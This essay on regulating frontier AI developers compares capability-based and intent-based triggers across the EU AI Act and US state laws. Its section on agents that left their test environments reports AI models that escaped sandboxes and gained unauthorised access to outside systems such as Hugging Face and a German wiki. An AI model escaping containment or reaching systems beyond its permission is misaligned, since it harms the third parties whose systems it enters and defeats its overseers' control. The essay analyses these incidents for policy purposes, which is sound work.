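# Regulating Frontier AI Developers: What They Could Do or What They Set Out to Do

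## What a developer could do and what it shows it intends

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Several governments have begun to regulate these companies because a model that helps people write software or study viruses may also help them break into computers or make weapons. Any such regulation needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings a developer or a model under the rule.

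Lawmakers can regulate a developer based on its latent capability or its demonstrated intent. Latent capability is what the developer could build, or what its models could do, whether or not either has happened or is planned. Demonstrated intent is a purpose shown by outward evidence such as plans, committed resources, internal use, release or sale. The choice changes who falls under the law. A company that owns enough chips to train a dangerous model, but shows no sign of wanting to, would be covered by a capability trigger but not an intent trigger. A startup that has announced such a model but cannot yet afford to train it would be covered only by an intent trigger.

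Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, distinguish two meanings of "frontier". It can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, or any model above a set level of risk, a group that comes to include models far behind the cutting edge. They thought the first definition more workable. Under it, though, a developer that stops building more advanced models can fall outside the category even though its existing models are as dangerous as before.

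### From training data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text and other data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, stored as model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can run. In post-training, developers refine the base model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter for harmful requests.

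Deployment, which means putting the model to use, comes only after this. It is internal when only the developer uses the model and external when outsiders can. The developer can give outsiders access through a website or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Monitoring and updates follow deployment.

A rule could apply at any of these points. Before training, Toner and Fist suggest, governments could require developers to report planned systems and the largest customers of computing providers to attest to how they will use the chips. During pre-training, regulators could look at the computing. Later, they could act on test results, first use by employees, release, or an ability discovered after release. Most lawmakers have focused on the later stages. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this to product law, which assumes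 that risks come from external use and that duties begin at market entry. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues for starting earlier. It points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before deployment.

A law that applied only at general release would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic developed and used internally in 2026. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training pointed to very strong abilities, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use. Employees began using an early version on February 24. In tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers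 without human help. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available and would offer it to a small number of partners for defensive security work, a decision its own scaling policy did not require. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal use as normal for the most advanced models.

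### Three kinds of latent capability

"Capability" can refer to three rather different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The first is the means to build a model that does not yet exist: chips, staff and know-how. Few companies have these, because acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Catching up costs much less. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward, because it needs a teacher, but it allows more companies to build something close to last year's best model than can build next year's. Even a company with the means to build a new model cannot reliably predict its abilities and often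 needs intensive testing to understand them, as Anderljung, Schuett and Trager point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

What a developer could do also includes the abilities of models it has finished but not released. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and both brought forward their own systems' move to newer standards to the first half of 2027. This ability was changing what two companies and a government did before any customer had bought or used the models, and the public learned of it because the companies chose to announce it.

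The last kind is found in models that people already use, where safeguards sometimes hold an ability back. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep a model's abilities from being misused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 goes to the public with filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as that model on such tasks. Two examiners would correctly report different capabilities if one tested the weights and the other tested the public product. Anthropic judges its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. When a developer publishes the weights, users can strip safeguards more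 easily and nobody can recall the model.

In other cases nobody has yet brought the ability out. Anderljung and colleagues note that researchers have regularly found new abilities in existing models through further training, better prompts or added tools. Testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do are called elicitation, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look safe.

For a regulator, these three kinds differ mostly in how much still has to happen before harm occurs. A company that has only the means to build a model must still spend months and a great deal of money. Once the model is finished, a decision to release it or a theft would be enough. After release, the only remaining barrier is a filter, or the fact that no one has yet tried what would cause the harm.

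### A ladder of demonstrated intent

Nobody outside a company can observe its purposes directly. Governments cannot observe each other's intentions directly either, and international relations scholars have a standard way to reason about them. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) explains that an action that requires no sacrifice could come equally from an actor with good or bad intentions, so observers learn little from it. They learn more from actions that use up resources the actor cannot recover or that limit its later choices. Applied to AI developers, this reasoning gives a rough ranking of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

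1. **General statements.** According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, frontier companies themselves expect that AI may match or surpass human intelligence by 2030. Such a forecast commits a company to nothing.
2. **A specific plan.** Kwon and Casper quote the goals of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Outsiders can check a dated goal, and missing it is embarrassing, but a company can still drop it for free.
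3. **Committed resources.** The company buys chips, assigns staff and starts a training run. Much of that money is gone whatever happens next.
4. **Internal use.** Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is then doing real work, which separates it from one still under development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the share of the company's internal code written by AI at about 90%.
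5. **Release.** Outsiders can use the model, and if the developer has published the weights it cannot take the step back.

The third rung is awkward because buying a building full of chips is evidence of both capability and intent. It suggests that the company could train a large model and probably wants to. Capability and intent remain distinct, but the evidence for them overlaps, and it overlaps most where regulators would most like early warning.

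The ladder ranks strength of evidence, not danger. Companies often run internal systems with fewer safeguards than their public products, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may give these systems access to private code or the power to start training runs. The same model can therefore pose risks on the fourth rung that it does not pose on the fifth. Observers also do not always weigh evidence in the ladder's order. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American and British officials had judged the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. Her "selective attention" account fitted the cases better than the theory of costly signals. In her account, leaders often give more weight to vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on counts of weapons.

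### Whose intent, and intent to do what

Releasing a model is strong evidence only that the developer wants to offer a product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that the model's abilities could cause serious damage if misused, and described the safeguards it had added for that reason. A company that wanted the damage would be unlikely to add them. Nearly every frontier developer has likewise shown only that it intends to build, use and sell powerful models, so a law that applied only to developers who intend harm would apply to almost none of them.

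Harm may come instead from a user. A criminal who asks a chatbot for help with an attack has an intent that the developer does not share and usually cannot see. Anderljung and colleagues observe that telling a harmful request from a beneficial one may depend on context the developer never receives. Safeguards address users' intent, and a developer that leaves them out may be careless without being malicious.

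A model's behavioural tendencies are distinct from both its capabilities and its developer's intentions. Models sometimes take reckless or destructive steps that no one asked for, and developers test for this separately from capabilities. In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from such behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. The new estimate is information about the models, and a regulator would be mistaken to treat it as evidence that the company wanted the behaviour.

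### Capability times intent

Defence analysts have long combined capability and intent in a single expression. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by J. David Singer:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the factors multiply, reducing either to zero reduces the perceived threat to zero. Singer favoured reducing capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. According to Greenhough, hostile intent disappeared instead, when the Soviet Union fell.

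Singer's expression has no natural units, but we can illustrate it by scoring capability and intent from 0 to 1. If a developer has a capability of 0.9 and observers can only narrow its intent to between 0.1 and 0.8, the threat is between 0.09 and 0.72. If the developer's capability is 0.1 and its intent is equally uncertain, the threat stays low, between 0.01 and 0.08. Uncertainty about intent therefore matters much more when the developer is highly capable.

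Intent and capability can both change quickly. If a board could move the company's intent from 0.1 to 0.8 in an afternoon, and a regulator would need months to respond, the regulator would be wise to plan for 0.8 from the start. This is the main argument for capability triggers. But a determined company with few chips can rent more or distil a rival's model, and a regulator who had watched only capability would notice late.

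Taken to its limit, this caution means assuming the worst intent of everyone and judging them by capability alone. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, argues against that habit in military planning, since judging whether a state will attack is "half the threat equation". The Soviet Union had 3,322 nuclear warheads at the time of the Cuban missile crisis and about 45,000 in 1986, and the United States lived with the larger number. Stigler concludes that Washington probably exaggerated the danger of the missiles in Cuba. The United States may instead have been lucky, but treating every capable actor as hostile still has real drawbacks.

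The formula has a further weakness when applied to AI developers. Singer was thinking of hostile intent, and if a developer has none, the product is zero. Yet Anderljung and colleagues stress that AI systems can cause harm that neither user nor developer intends, and thieves can steal a well-meaning company's model weights. "Intent" is better read as the intent to build, run or release a model, with accident and theft considered separately.

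### Models, uses and the three comparisons

The choice between capability and intent is separate from the more familiar debate over whether governments should regulate AI models or their uses, and it arises in both cases. A rule about models might apply once tests show that a model can help design a weapon, or once its developer prepares to sell the model. A rule about medical uses might cover every system that can suggest a diagnosis, or only those their makers market for diagnosis. The choice also arises under entity-based regulation, which covers a company because of its size or activity.

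Officials in three older fields have faced the choice between judging ability and judging intent for decades, in different forms. In merger law, competition authorities sometimes have to assess a potential entrant, a firm that is outside a market but could enter it and might do so. They must decide whether the ability to enter is enough or whether they need evidence of a plan. AI regulators face a similar problem with a developer that has the means to build a model but has not built it.

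Export controls deal with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Officials restrict some goods because of what they are. For others they rely on end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with the item, so the relevant intent is mainly the user's.

Nuclear verification is the closest comparison for the problem of intent that can change quickly. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a government may hide its aims or revise them. Inspectors therefore watch materials and facilities, and analysts estimate breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for a weapon. The comparison is weakest on the physical side, because a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium.

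## What existing AI laws take as their trigger

The main binding rules written for frontier developers are in the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Lawmakers rely mostly on capability to decide which developers and models to cover, and mostly on conduct, such as releasing a model, to decide when a developer must act. Intent plays a smaller part, either as a plan to train a large model or as the purpose for which a developer built a system.

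The EU, California and New York identify capable models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, but a developer can calculate it before training starts.

| Law | Whom or what it covers | What starts the main duties | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission: crossing the line, or knowing that the model will cross it. Most other duties: placing the model on the market | Capability, then conduct |
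| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that have begun training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, used or intended; most duties need revenue above $500 million too | Release to outsiders, "extensive" internal use, the end of each quarter | Capability, a planned training run and company size, then conduct |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 1, 2027) | Nearly the same, with a link to New York | The same, plus registration before developing a model | As in California |
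| Illinois SB 315 (in force from the start of 2027) | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit, from 2028 | The developer's status |

### The EU: capability first, then the market

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, current to July 27, 2026, a model is classed as having systemic risk if tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify, and the Commission can change this threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

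According to the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold may submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Compute therefore creates a presumption but does not settle whether a model is designated, and the developer's purposes play no part.

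The duty to notify the Commission arises from what the model will be able to do, but the deadline depends on what the developer has decided. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". Suppose a company has a cluster that performs 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, or about 7 × 10^23 a day. Its model will pass 10^25 FLOP after about 14 days of training. If the two weeks ran only from that point, the Commission might first hear of the model a month into the run. Instead, they start when the developer knows that the run will be big enough, which could be before training begins. Outsiders would struggle to prove when the developer decided on a run of that size.

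Most of the remaining duties depend on two terms from product law. "Placing on the market" means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU, either to a customer or for the developer's own use, "for its intended purpose". Article 55 sets the main duties for systemic-risk models, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Those duties apply once the developer places the model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains.

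The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act that both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also commits companies to assess risks across a model's whole life. But the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers, as Kwon and Casper point out. That commitment therefore doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that its developer never brings to market.

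### Where the EU does use intent

Intent matters more directly in other parts of the AI Act. Some of the rules for "high-risk" systems depend on whether a system is a safety component of a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes this depend on the purpose the provider assigns to the system. Two identical systems could fall under different rules if one company describes its product as preventing accidents and the other describes it as a convenience.

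The same amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers considered capability and intent separately in this ban. A company may develop the technical ability to generate images, but it may not market a system that is intended to produce the banned material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material.

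That second prohibition on marketing matters most for general-purpose models, because their developers can nearly always say truthfully that they intended something else. Under it, regulators need only show that the harm was foreseeable and the safeguards were inadequate. The frontier provisions don't draw such fine distinctions, perhaps because banned images are much easier to define than systemic risk.

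### Research, testing and use inside the company

Two exemptions, one based on the developer's purpose and the other on timing, could take an unreleased frontier model out of the AI Act altogether. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, though it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

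Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from an AI safety organisation, reads both narrowly. A model that also speeds up commercial work does not meet the "sole purpose" condition, and the Act elsewhere distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. The memorandum borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled work on a laboratory scale. A model built to simulate how a fruit fly moves would pass this test, but one that writes code for the company's next commercial model would not. On this reading, Article 2(8) stops applying once a model is deployed in any way, including internally.

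The case for covering internal use then runs as follows:

1. Employees can do little with a bare model, so the company connects it to tools and other software, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When staff start working with that system, the company has put it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market.
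4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer has used the model.

Recital 97 also has an exception for purely internal processes, but it depends partly on the model's capability. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company can use the exception only if the process is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and if the model does not carry systemic risk. A company could therefore use the exception for a modest model that sorts its own invoices, but not for a frontier model doing the same job.

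The argument has weak points. The Act's main provision on scope mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself. The argument also requires the developer to use the model in the EU, while the best-known frontier developers do much of their work in the United States. Apollo Research suggests that having European staff or sending output to Europe might satisfy this requirement, but calls the matter an open question. The Commission's guidelines will not settle it, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

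The exemptions can also fail to cover people who seem to deserve them more. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers may lose them. Their duties would be much lighter than a frontier developer's, but a doctoral student who uploads a small model may trigger the law when a company testing a far more dangerous one does not.

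### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and then by revenue. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model for which it "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

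The words "intends to use" make a developer's intent relevant only once training has started. A company that has announced an enormous model and bought the chips for it is not covered until then. Once training starts, the words bring the developer under the law before the run passes 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the earlier example would need nearly five months to pass that threshold, so without those words its owner could avoid the law for almost the whole run. The intent concerns only the size of the run, so the law treats reckless and careful developers the same way.

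The revenue threshold, a form of entity-based regulation, exempts start-ups from the heavier duties. It could also exempt a well-funded lab that keeps its models in-house and sells nothing. The state's rules on internal use would then not cover that lab, because they apply only to large developers.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions. In both states, according to Kwon and Casper, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and developers must publish a transparency report before they do so. Separate provisions deal with internal use. Large developers must:

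- explain in a published safety framework how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- review those assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively" in-house
- send the state a confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter.

An incident triggers a duty to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California, unlike New York, also protects employees who work on such risks when they report concerns.

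New York also requires a large developer to register by filing a statement with the state's financial regulator before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, and to renew the statement every two years. A duty that applies before development can only depend on a company's plans. But if a company becomes a frontier developer only once it has started a training run, the duty probably won't apply to a newcomer before development. It would apply that early only to companies that already qualify and are preparing another model.

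Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. The requirement depends on a company's status as a large frontier developer, so a developer cannot postpone an audit by delaying a release.

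### Gaps in the coverage of internal use

Many existing legal texts could be interpreted to cover models that never leave the company. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. No court had adopted these broader interpretations. California and New York have since defined "deploy" narrowly and addressed internal use in separate clauses. This is clearer, but it makes the regulation of internal use depend on how well those clauses work.

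In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps, one of which is uncertainty about scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, so it is unclear whether it depends on hours of use, the number of employees, or how far the company relies on the results. The problem is worse in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could keep a very capable system in-house for years without facing the ban.

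The laws can also miss changes to internal models. Regulators can check a public product when a new version comes out, but an internal model may get new training, tools and permissions every week. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company has no duty to update the assessment if it regards each adjustment as minor. Both the state laws and the EU's Code let the company decide what counts as a major change. California and New York do require a report each quarter, but the model it describes may already have changed.

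The third gap, in what regulators know, is the hardest to close. Before demanding documents, a regulator must know that the law covers the company or model, but the evidence for that is often in those documents. New York's register lists the companies to ask, but not the models they run. Both states receive summaries they cannot independently check. In the EU, developers owe detailed model reports only for models they place on the market. For other models, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process.

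Illinois's audit requirement, which came after Kwon and Casper's paper, may help with this last problem because an auditor inside the company does not need to know in advance what to ask for. But an annual audit does little about weekly changes, and the first audits are still more than a year away.

### Agents that left their test environments

Kwon and Casper worked from the texts of the laws. Several accidents in the summer of 2026 provided real cases to which those texts could be applied. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies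 during a cybersecurity test because it mistook them for part of the exercise.

OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. A capability trigger would suit this case well, because the model had just demonstrated a dangerous ability. A release trigger would not cover it, and neither would a trigger based on harmful intent, since OpenAI meant only to run a test.

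Even the EU's "own use" route is hard to apply, because the definition of putting into service requires use for the system's intended purpose, and nobody intended the system to break into a stranger's servers. The exclusion of real-world testing from Article 2(8) does not obviously help either, because the companies had not planned a real-world test, even though the agents ended up in the real world.

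Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting duties. Article 2(8) exempts testing before market entry, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. Aviation authorities solved a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on flights of certified aircraft.

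The Commission seems to disagree about at least some test incidents. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act about models that left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. That position makes sense only if the reporting duty can cover events during testing.

OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which duty it was fulfilling. The Code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In the wiki case, nothing was stolen and no one has shown measurable harm. If reporting deadlines depend on damage, a model can behave in ways nobody intended without triggering one, and regulators don't hear about the near misses from which they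 could learn most.

### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, and have them restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, though withdrawal does little about a model that was never on the market. Companies also face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

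Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific advisers on October 9 that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the requests covered, among other topics, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

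Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has the power to go further. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, answered that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Those who share the official's view compare the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

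That answer introduces a trigger based on consequences. Its appeal is that the people whose systems an agent enters do not care whether its maker had released it. But the trigger is poorly suited to prevention, because a duty to contain a model is most useful before the model gets out, and on the official's account the Commission could not enforce that duty until afterwards. Developers running the same tests with the same precautions would also be treated differently under the law depending on whose agent escaped and where its victims had customers. Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of Article 2(8), but it leaves the most capable models unsupervised when their makers know least about them.

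Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. Gori also pointed to the EU's law on defective products, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. With AI, a court would have to decide whether a developer can simply say that it never wanted the accident, or should be judged only on what it did to prevent it.

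The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that theory, the alleged violation would have occurred before any agent escaped, and the Commission would have to defend applying the Act to the testing phase that its own official said it would leave alone.

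## Computing power, spending or tested ability as the mark of capability

A rule based on capability needs a legal way to measure it. Lawmakers can use the amount of computing that went into a model, how much its developer spends, or tests of what the model can do. Developers know their planned compute and spending before training starts, so these measures can give earlier warning than tests, which can't be run until a model exists. But compute and spending are less direct measures of the danger.

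### Training compute

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds compute attractive as a trigger partly because it is easy to measure and nobody can get much of it without expensive hardware. A company can also apply the test to itself without waiting for an official's opinion. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws comes from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. No model on the market had crossed it then, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The first was Grok 3, in February 2025.

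California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed that September. The bill would have required developers of models above the threshold to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Critics objected that the threshold would cover ordinary models as computing got cheaper, so legislators limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million.

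Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use SB 1047 to show what is wrong with this kind of trigger. They accept proxies, which the law uses all the time, but no research had linked the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to catastrophic risk. The bill's supporters mostly meant the threshold to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, which they assumed would need far more training compute.

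In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through a question before answering. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding, without the massive training run that many people had expected. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this kind do better when they have more computing time to think about each question, so two copies of the same model can differ in ability. Their training compute would be identical. It would also be the same for one small model as for hundreds of copies of it working together.

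The o1-mini episode shows that compute had become a poor guide to which models were most capable, but not that a catastrophically dangerous model would have escaped the law. The model was good at mathematics and coding, which is some way short of being able to cause mass casualties. Its training compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI did not publish it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan rely partly on a Microsoft paper's estimate of the model's size, which they admit could be mistaken.

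### What counts as training

Even a good threshold needs a definition of what to count, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions legislators would have to answer. One is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which other models produce and developers now use for part of their training. Another is whether to count the work lost when a large training run fails partway, as often happens, and the developer restarts from a saved copy.

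Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP on its final run, 3 × 10^25 on synthetic data and 2 × 10^25 on training that it had to discard. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If either the synthetic data or the discarded training is left out, the model falls below it. Two states with the same threshold in their statutes could therefore disagree about whether the model is covered, and the developer would have good reason to prefer the lower count.

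A model that learns continually is still being trained while customers use it, so a popular but harmless assistant could cross the threshold simply because millions of people talk to it. Legislators could count only the periods when the weights change quickly, but they would have to set a minimum rate of change.

The hardest case is AI that does AI research. A developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture, the basic design of a model, and then train a second model on that design with a tenth of the compute. If the law ignores the second model's origins, it misses the kind of model that automated research lets developers train with little compute. If the second model is covered because the first was, lawmakers must decide whether the third and fourth are covered too, and whether the rule extends to designs that human researchers helped to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan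 say these questions can be answered, but each has many possible answers, and training methods change faster than statutes.

### When a proxy stops tracking its target

The general problem is governance misspecification, in which a rule's proxy stops tracking the rule's purpose. Officials can enforce such a rule perfectly and still regulate the wrong models.

A fixed compute threshold can become both too narrow and too broad. It will be too narrow for someone who wants to regulate every model with a certain dangerous ability if better methods reduce the compute that ability requires. Suppose they cut it to a third every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. The law will be too broad for someone who wants to regulate only the few models at the cutting edge, because cheaper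 chips let more companies train models above 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research institute, of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Distillation also lets capable models fall below the threshold. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision to match California's wording, which reopened the gap.

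Adjusting the training compute threshold, however often, doesn't fully solve the problem either if ability now depends heavily on post-training and thinking time, because the threshold measures something else. When legislators first considered compute thresholds, the usual view was that about 99% of training compute went into pre-training. By 2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow.

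### Regulating the company by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that legislators stop asking which models are dangerous and ask which companies are at the frontier. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many of the risks come from what a company does, not from the properties of any one model. Thieves might steal a poorly guarded training method, an insider might sabotage safety systems, or two models might be dangerous only in combination.
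2. Companies change more slowly than models. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and legislators without technical training can follow their budgets more easily than their training methods.
3. American law already works this way where products change quickly. Regulators supervise banks and insurers largely as institutions, whereas they approve drugs one by one, because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it has left the factory.
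4. An important purpose of regulation at this stage is to find out which abilities and tendencies are dangerous. A law that applies only once a model is known to be dangerous needs the answer before it can help anyone look for it.

From these they conclude that a characteristic of the company should bring it under the law. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, "or plans to spend" that much in the current one. The research must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at around human level or above. The spending threshold measures capability, but the references to plans and aims also make intent relevant. Because the aim need only be foreseeable, a company cannot escape the law by denying that it wanted such a model.

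The first premise is the most persuasive, and it supports duties that cover the whole company, but it doesn't by itself require a spending trigger. A legislature could apply those duties to any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step. The second premise has exceptions. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers were leaving to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Google's parent company is an investor and is providing computing for at least the first year. A new company like this could have frontier know-how and plenty of chips while its accounts show little spending, unless the law counts the value of donated computing as spending.

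Dividing the spending among several subsidiaries is a more obvious way around the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have tests for treating related companies as one. A sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice, since there are so few firms at the frontier.

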